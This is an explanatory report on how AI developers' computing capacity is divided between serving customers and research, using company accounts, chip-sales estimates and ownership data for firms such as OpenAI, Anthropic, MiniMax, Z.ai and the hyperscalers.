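# How computing capacity is divided between commercial AI and AI research, and who controls it

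## AI computing capacity and the work that competes for it

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Companies that develop models use it for serving, which means running finished models for customers and other outside users, and for research, which means developing new models. Both use similar chips, and often the same ones, so in any given week chip time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Most of these companies do not own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and Google DeepMind receives an allocation from its parent, Google. Researchers and policymakers follow how compute is divided between serving and research for commercial reasons and, increasingly, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

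### Chips, data centres and units

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and running the model, known as inference, uses them to turn a request into an answer. Both require a huge amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel. AI chips do this arithmetic fast. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they trade efficiency at other kinds of calculation for efficiency at AI calculations. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

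A data centre supplies AI chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. One standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips.

Analysts measure capacity in three ways. One is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which compares chips by peak speed. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e.

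Electrical power is the second measure, and companies disclose it more readily than chip counts. A gigawatt figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, and Epoch AI puts the whole-site figure 20–50% higher. Computing capacity per megawatt also depends on the type of chip. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts of equipment power, or roughly 790 H100e per megawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts, or roughly 1,180 H100e per megawatt. New Carlisle runs on Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation.

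The third measure is dollars a year. To turn spending into chips, an analyst divides it by the price of an H100e for one hour times the 8,760 hours in a year. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic's spending at the end of 2024 ran at about $3.58 billion a year, and the assumed price is $1.95 an hour:

$$\frac{\$3.58\ \text{billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

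Because neither input is certain, the 90% range runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from both its power and its cloud spending, so the two results can be checked against each other. For the end of 2025, it gets 1.74 million H100e from the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts and 1.64 million from its reported spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The 2025 power estimate assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the equipment inside the sites. If it covers the whole sites, the estimate would fall to little more than a million.

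H100e measures only arithmetic, but inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone (*Data Insights*). An accurate H100e count can therefore be a poor guide to how many agents a company could run.

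### From a stock of chips to chip-hours

All three units describe a stock of computing capacity or, in the case of dollars, the rent on it. The competing uses divide a flow of chip-hours. One chip available for a full day provides 24 chip-hours.

The computing done in a year is less than the stock of chips suggests, partly because chips take time to install. About 20 million H100e had left the chip sellers by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. Installed chips also sit idle or go down for maintenance, and large data centres typically draw 60–80% of their rated power on average. Finally, capacity grows during the year, so the year-end figure is higher than the year's average. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during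 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts, and multiplying the December figure by the 8,760 hours in a year would overstate the year's chip-hours by about two-thirds.

### What the chips do

Serving, which means running models to answer users' requests, covers both paying customers and free users. Demand follows people's waking hours, so a company with enough chips to answer promptly at the daily peak has spare chips at night.

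Experiments are trial runs at various sizes that show which ideas work before a company commits to a large model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists several other research uses, including models that a company trains but never releases. Data generation means using existing models to write training material for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The attempts, called rollouts, are inference, and only the last step is training in the narrow sense.

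The final training run, which produces the version a company releases, can occupy a large block of chips for weeks. Yet it accounts for less than half of research spending at the three companies Denain and Wu examined.

Internal inference means running models for the company's own purposes, for example as coding or research agents. Idle capacity is the rest: chips under repair, waiting for a job, or held in reserve for a surge in customer demand.

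AI research uses inference as well as training, so the share of computing capacity used for inference does not measure the share used to serve customers. Data generation, rollouts and research agents all use inference for research. A company could report that inference takes most of its chips and still devote most of them to research.

Over any period the uses must add up to the whole:

$$C = S + E + D + L + F + I + U$$

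Here C is the chip-hours available, S serving, E experiments, D data generation, L reinforcement learning, F final training runs, I internal inference and U unused hours. Each hour counts in only one category, so reinforcement learning in a released model's final training run counts in F, and L covers the rest. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 H100e available for one day has 24,000 chip-hours.

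| Use | Chip-hours | Research? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving (S) | 9,600 | No |
| Experiments (E) | 5,000 | Yes |
| Data generation (D) | 1,400 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning outside final runs (L) | 2,000 | Yes |
| Final training run (F) | 2,400 | Yes |
| Internal inference (I) | 1,200 | Yes, if all of it is research agents |
| Unused (U) | 2,400 | No |
| Total (C) | 24,000 | |

Research uses 12,000 of the company's 24,000 available chip-hours, or 50% of capacity. The research share is measured against the 21,600 hours in actual use, which makes it 56%. If customers want 3,000 more chip-hours and repairs account for 1,400 of the 2,400 unused hours, only 1,000 hours are free to meet the new demand. The other 2,000 must come out of research until the company can rent or install more chips.

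A company pays for an experiment's chips even while they wait between runs or while someone debugs a failed job. Denain and Wu point out that a dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run. An activity's share of a company's computing in a given month can differ depending on whether it is measured in spending, chip-hours or calculations.

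### Moving chips from one use to another

A company can choose how to divide its existing chips between commercial work and research only if the same chips can do both. Some companies do switch chips between the two, and quickly. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints an early 2025 text in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its routine. During the day, DeepSeek used all the machines in its service to run its models for users, and at night it switched some of them to research and training. The machines all used the same chip, Nvidia's H800, which made switching easier than it would be with a mix of chips.

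Computing fleets that mix different kinds of chips are becoming the norm. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on chips, software, networks, power and latency (the delay before a response). OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño. Such a chip suits serving, data generation and research agents, but it doesn't fit naturally into a training run.

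Memory limits how easily models can share chips, even when the chips are identical. A chip that serves users stores the model's weights and a running record of each conversation. Loading a second model onto the chip leaves less room for those records, which limits how long the conversations can be. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips, avoids this by keeping one model at a time on a group of chips and handing the whole group over to the next model, which takes some seconds. That delay hardly matters for an overnight loan, but it matters a good deal to a customer waiting for the chips to come back. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also finds that memory capacity is an extremely important limit on agent inference, so two chips with the same H100e rating may differ greatly in how well they run agents.

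Networks and location make it easier to use training chips for serving than serving chips for training. According to *ROSE* (2026), a paper on lending serving chips to reinforcement learning, many organisations keep their training and rollout machines together on very fast links, while the serving machines may sit in other data centres behind much slower ones. Training one model across thousands of chips requires constant data exchange among them, so scattered serving chips make a poor training cluster, though they are good enough for rollouts, which need far less data exchange. A remote site built for training, however, can serve customers almost anywhere, because the network delay is small compared with the time a model takes to write an answer. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a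 thousand-word answer.

Contracts can prevent an AI developer from switching chips from commercial use to research, even when the hardware could do both. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own platforms. Epoch AI notes that the developers may lack operational control over the chips that run the models there, in which case they could not use those chips for research.

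### Owning, renting, using and directing

That last case shows why "whose chips are these?" can have more than one right answer. A chip's owner holds it as property, alone or with investors. A renter pays for time on it for a period. The user is whoever's work runs on it, and the party that directs it has the right to decide what that work is and to change it.

At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, the owner and the user are different companies. SpaceXAI owns it, and Anthropic rents it and chooses which jobs to run, within whatever limits the lease sets. Google owns its chips and decides how many go to DeepMind, to cloud customers and to products such as search. DeepMind runs its research on its allotment, without a lease. The roles are least clear when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft operates the chips that run the models, and since a renegotiation in April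 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue. OpenAI does not direct those chips, and whether it "uses" them depends on the definition.

Some published counts of AI chips group them by owner and others by user. Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud company in its data on owners and under the developer in its data on users, so adding the two datasets would count that chip twice. Neither dataset shows who could reassign the chip at short notice, which is what matters most for any question about control.

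### When AI systems do the research

An AI system that does research uses some of the total computing capacity to run, which is internal inference, and more of it for the experiments and training runs it proposes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, a form of internal inference, had recently been doubling about every month. That figure values the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay, so it does not convert directly into chip-hours.

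Serving hardware also needs less adaptation for research agents than for any other use, because an agent places much the same demands on a chip whether it works for the company or for a customer. If the hypothetical company above gave half its serving hours to research agents, their daily total would rise from 1,200 chip-hours to 6,000 without any new chips. The agents would still need computing capacity for their experiments, and the company would lose income. Friar says customer growth funds further research and infrastructure, so a developer that severely limits its customers' computing capacity for a long time may have fewer chips later.

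Companies can also move computing capacity from research to serving users, and at least one policy proposal relies on this. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggested that society define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed such a threshold, incentives would steer its compute and staff from that research to serving users, new applications, or work that makes automated research safer.

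## What company accounts show about research and customer spending

The amount of compute a developer could move between research and serving depends on how much each uses now. Developers rarely publish chip-hours by use, so outsiders estimate the split from spending. Enough financial information is public to do this for four companies. All four spent more on research than on serving, though the quality of the figures varies a lot.

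| Company and period | Research | Serving | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents seen by journalists, partly forecasts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press report; serving derived from a profit margin |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under $3.0 billion | At least 60% | Unaudited company total, estimated division |
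| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Stock exchange listing document |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Stock exchange listing document |

Epoch AI assembled the spending figures in every row except Anthropic's for 2026. Each percentage is research spending divided by the total for research and serving. The cost of idle chips is included somewhere in these columns, so the percentages measure shares of spending and only roughly approximate shares of chip-hours.

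### OpenAI in 2024

The OpenAI figures come from documents the company shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. They put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full sum $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research.

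The two-year guess has a limited effect on the research share, which would be 69% with no spreading and 77% with a three-year schedule.

A bigger weakness is that the last quarter of 2024 was still a forecast when OpenAI wrote the documents. Epoch AI checked the totals against other information about the company. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost heavily, which fits a compute bill of about $6 billion. If inference cost $1.8 billion, about half of revenue would be left as margin, which is plausible for a software service.

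Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, or two and a half times the 2024 total. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 figure separates research from serving. A company growing this fast can change that split within a year, so the 74% applies only to 2024.

### Anthropic in 2025

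In December 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported projections for the year that Anthropic called "optimistic": $4.5 billion of revenue, $4.1 billion spent on training models, and a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so those costs would be 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of this as spending on inference.

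The research figure is reported, while the $2.7 billion serving figure is derived from direct costs. It is too high if those costs include payment fees and customer support as well as chips, and too low if they leave out free users.

Anthropic's later filings allow a check on the sum of the press figures for research and serving. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned share sale, appeared on October 26, 2026, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later with third-quarter results. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The press figures total $6.8 billion for the year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. Costs were about $2.0 billion in the third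 quarter of 2025 and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so steady growth would put the fourth quarter at about $2.6 billion. The press total therefore looks about right, perhaps a little low, but this check cannot confirm how the total divides between research and serving.

### Anthropic's compute costs by quarter

News reports and analyses of the two filings contain enough totals and ratios to calculate figures for six of the last seven quarters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives totals of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue that quarter was $376 million, so compute came to $0.94 billion, which leaves $1.39 billion for the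 second quarter. For 2026, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter to the second, which splits the $8.945 billion into $3.39 billion and $5.56 billion.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
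| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.4–2.6 (inferred above) | about $1.20–1.30 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 |

The figures in the last column cover all compute, including research. They fell because revenue grew much faster than compute spending, and they would have fallen even if the cost of serving a customer had not changed. Sacra similarly warns that the ratio of revenue to compute spending does not establish a gross margin.

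Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. According to the amendment, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with long-term capacity, which is part of about $895 billion in commitments.

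Spending is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic added. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term capacity cost one and a half times as much as capacity under a long contract, and that Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion would then have bought as much compute as $3.3 billion would under a long contract. Compute would have grown by about 48% between the two quarters, while spending on it rose 77%.

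Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The total is a reported but unaudited expense. The derivation of the customer share isn't available, so the best available test of that estimate is whether it fits the other figures.

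If serving took a third of the $8.945 billion, it cost $2.98 billion, or 18 cents for each dollar of first-half revenue. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 work out at 60 cents, so the two estimates are consistent only if serving became much cheaper relative to revenue. Monthly revenue was about seven times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, while monthly serving costs would have been at most 2.2 times as high. More efficient models, higher-priced products, fuller use of reserved chips and a difference in what the two estimates count as serving could each explain part of that gap. The table's two rows for Anthropic therefore don't establish that the research share rose. The absolute amount is more certain. If most of the bill was research, Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on it in six months, more than the $4.1 billion reported for all of 2025.

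### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listings required them to publish detailed accounts, so Epoch AI could take their research and serving costs directly from the companies' own documents. These figures are the best documented in the set, but they cover by far the smallest companies. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's $142 million.

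The high research shares of Z.ai and MiniMax partly reflect how little they sold. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $9 million on inference. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $38 million on inference. A developer with few customers will have a high research share even if its research spending is modest. However, both companies spent heavily on research compute relative to staff, about three times as much at MiniMax and about two and a half times as much at Z.ai.

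The accounts still have gaps. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's research figure covers fees paid to outside compute providers but leaves out the hardware that Z.ai owns. It is also unclear which periods some figures cover. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. The two figures can hardly both be right, since MiniMax was surely paying for research in late 2024. For Z.ai, the two sources give $216 million for the year to June 2025 and $183 million for the last six months of that period. That would mean spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, which is possible but steep enough to suggest that a period may be mislabelled here too.

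### Why final training runs are a small part of research

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The companies' own figures supply the research total. The cost of the final runs is harder to get, because developers seldom publish it. For most models, Denain and Wu start from an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and convert it to dollars:

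$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed used for the calculations that training requires. For the Chinese models, Denain and Wu use the H800's peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is half the H100's speed on shorter 8-bit numbers. They assume 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour.

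At 25% utilisation, one chip completes 989 trillion × 0.25 × 3,600, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁷, operations in an hour. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 1.12 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same model costs $1.2 million with the most favourable values in both ranges and $5.6 million with the least favourable. Denain and Wu handle this spread with a simulation of 50,000 random draws. Each draw applies one utilisation and one price to all of a company's models, because they regard both as conditions of the market and the period. If the assumed price is too high, it overstates the cost of every model, so the errors do not cancel out.

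OpenAI's largest run of the period, GPT-4.5, got different treatment, because more was known about the cluster than about the number of operations. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Middle values of 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give about $390 million:

$$63{,}000 \times 122 \times 24 \times \$2.12 \approx \$390\ \text{million}$$

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final training runs. Even if every input to the estimate were at the top of its range, which is very unlikely, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget. Final training runs therefore almost certainly made up less than half of OpenAI's research spending.

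MiniMax's figure is less certain, because a single video model, Hailuo 02, contributes somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to about 12%. This is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the research total. The share also depends on which dates the spending covers. If MiniMax's $141 million covers nine months, a full year at the same rate would cost $188 million, and the share would be about 17%.

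The biggest technical uncertainty is how far below peak speed chips run during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 10% and 3%, so the choice between them changes the estimated cost of reinforcement learning by a factor of about three. This matters little for models that had only a little reinforcement learning, but the final run for a model that had a lot could be considerably more expensive than the ordinary training rate suggests.

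These percentages are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of computation. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of the computation.

Final runs take a small fraction of a frontier developer's research compute because the developer has to test many plausible ideas to learn which work at scale. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier would put a larger share into final runs, since they can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

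### Spending that could count as research or serving

Free use is the simplest case that is hard to classify, and how a company books it can change the apparent research share even when the chips do the same work. Suppose a company spends $100 million answering paying customers, $40 million answering free users and $160 million on research. Serving includes all outside users, so the research share is 160/300, or 53%. If the company books free use as marketing and an analyst sees only the cost of serving paying customers, the share appears to be 62%. If the company books free use under research, because free users try out new models, the share becomes 67%.

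The effect could be large at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Many of them pay nothing. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on the free tier, which would make some of the cost of serving free users a cost of earning revenue. Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin for 2025 may cover only paying customers, in which case Epoch AI's $2.7 billion figure leaves out free users.

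Companies can also train models on customer conversations. The chip time used to answer a customer counts as serving, even if the company later trains on the conversation. That training uses more chip time, which counts as research. Counting the original answer as research too would count the same chip time twice. However, a company may offer cheap or free access partly to collect training material, and there is no way to divide a single answer in its accounts between serving the customer and collecting that material.

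Customers sometimes use a company's models for AI research. Anthropic says that MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, which means training a model on another model's answers. Denain and Wu cite this as a possible reason for MiniMax's high share of final runs. The exchanges were serving for Anthropic but data generation for MiniMax, done on chips that MiniMax's own compute bill may not include. Adding up developers' research budgets will therefore miss AI research that one company does through another's serving.

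Reinforcement learning makes an "inference" line in company accounts hard to interpret, because the model's attempts at tasks during training are inference but count as research. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's training and research spending, so how costs are split between those two doesn't affect its estimate, but counting research as inference still could. If, say, $300 million of the $1.8 billion listed as inference had paid for training attempts, research spending would have been $5.3 billion, or 78% of the total.

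When a cloud company sells a developer's model to its own customers, the developer's accounts may not include the cost of the chips that run it. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion inference bill for 2024 leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products and cloud. It considers Microsoft's spending significant but possibly smaller than OpenAI's inference bill. If the two were equal, research would have taken 58% of all the compute devoted to OpenAI's models that year, compared with 74% of OpenAI's own compute spending.

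Anthropic's research share is harder to determine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales bring in over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company or earns through each. Its research share depends on who records the sale. For example, the chips answering a cloud customer's requests might cost $30 while Anthropic spends $60 on research. If Anthropic records the sale and pays the cloud company for the chips, its research share is 60/90, or 67%. If the cloud company records the sale, covers the cost of the chips and pays Anthropic a fee, Anthropic's accounts show no serving cost and its research share is 100%.

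The operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by 2.13 percentage points in a single quarter. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models. Either way of recording the sale could produce that rise, so it does not show which company records the chips in its accounts.

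### What the accounts leave out

Accounts record what a company pays for capacity, which can be a poor guide to how the company uses it. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic has mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. An idle chip therefore costs as much as a busy one. They compare this to an airline's payments on leased aircraft, which are due whether or not the seats are full. The prospectus does not disclose how much of the contracted capacity the suppliers have delivered or how much is in use.

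Sharing chips between uses makes it even harder to tell from the accounts how much computing goes to research. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for serving customers, uses them for that 16 hours a day and lends them to researchers for the other eight. Research gets a third of the chip-hours, but if the company records the whole reservation as a cost of serving customers, the accounts show no research spending on those chips. An outsider would need a log of the jobs to work out research's share.

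Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly, and it accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Part of a lease payment may count as interest, which companies normally report outside operating expenses. Future compute expenses may therefore not be comparable with those in the table above, even if Anthropic keeps using its chips in the same way.

Revenue doesn't measure the volume of serving either. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and most of Anthropic's customers with usage-based contracts pay by the token. Sacra lists $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and $50 for Fable 5.1. At those prices, $1 billion of output sales could represent 100 trillion Sonnet tokens or 20 trillion Fable tokens. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second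 and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, Nolan reports, so the volume of work grew faster than sales. The prospectus gives neither token volumes nor the cost per token, and Strauss and O'Reilly want the American securities regulator to correct that omission.

None of the spending breakdowns for the four companies lists internal inference separately. A company may book its research agents under research, under general costs or, if they share machines with customers, under serving. The little information available comes from isolated projects. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in a 21-hour search of biological data. Even at Fable 5.1's output price, the highest on Sacra's list, an outside customer would have paid about $10,500 for those tokens. Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter was $9.86 billion,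 so a project of this size would be too small to notice in the total.

Anthropic's accounts show that its compute costs rose 77% in a quarter, but not how much of the increase went to AI systems contributing to its progress. This omission is becoming more important. Rijo reports that in the November amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it may imminently meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

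## What chip sales and power figures show about owners and users

Chip counts measure physical capacity and can cover the whole world, whereas financial accounts measure compute in dollars and only cover companies whose accounts have become public. No company publishes a full count of its AI chips, so analysts either use chip makers' sales to work out who bought the chips, or use a developer's power supply to work out which chips it could run. Epoch AI has done most of the public work of this kind. It bases its estimates of what Google and Meta use on its estimates of what they own, which are in turn based on sales, so an error in the sales figures affects both.

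### How many chips the makers have sold

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, but seldom how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates the number by splitting each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks by Nvidia's executives, and dividing each part by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts. The 2024 price range for the H100 and the similar H200 is $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

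Nvidia's chief executive has given shipment totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. By October 2025, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15% too low, and each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so its combined estimate in H100e is about 7% below Nvidia's total.

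Epoch AI uses different methods for the other makers. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's statements about its revenue to estimate how much Google pays, then divides that by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed its total number of Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, the main Chinese maker, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

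Epoch AI has revised some of these estimates substantially, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. In January 2026, on advice from experts, it assumed that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had previously thought. This raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%. In March, after Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowered its compute estimate by roughly 0.7 million H100 equivalents.

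The world total has risen too. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e, and the figure for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million. Most of the difference is probably new sales, since makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

### Who bought them

Through 2025, Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon owned all the Trainium chips, so the hard part is dividing Nvidia's sales among owners. Nvidia's biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the five largest American data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, sometimes counting Meta among them and sometimes not. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies.

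Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Meta presumably bought little else, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 11%. Epoch AI had no new analyst figures for 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when that spending was growing fast, mostly because of AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it is a judgment that no disclosure from Meta confirms.

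A share of revenue also understates a large buyer's share of chips, because large buyers pay less for each one. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With half the market and a 10% discount, this is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI uses 3–6% as the range.

It uses whatever data is available for the smaller owners. Almost all of SpaceXAI's chips are at its two Memphis sites, whose size is fairly well known. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and is by far the largest of the newer cloud companies, discloses its power capacity. Chinese purchases are estimated mainly from sales of the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules, plus Huawei's output. Everything left over goes into a category called "Other".

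| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14 million | 71% |
| – Google alone | 5.0 million | 25% |
| – Meta alone | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| Chips smuggled to China | 0.66 million | 3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | under 3 million | about 13% |

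The combined 71% share comes from Epoch AI's quarterly series, which starts at 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports Google's one-quarter share and the Chinese share. Three-quarters of Google's compute is in its own TPUs, and the 90% range for those TPUs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. The width of that range, 1.4 million H100e, is more than CoreWeave's total compute.

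The hyperscalers' share could be anywhere from 71% to about 75%, depending on which version of Epoch AI's total the 71% figure is based on. In April 2026, the *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data reported that Epoch AI had counted about a million H100e twice because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from "Other". Removing a million from the total of 21 million raises the hyperscalers' share by three or four points.

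"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and many of the projects that governments outside the United States promote to build national capacity. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI" and said they made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The category also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

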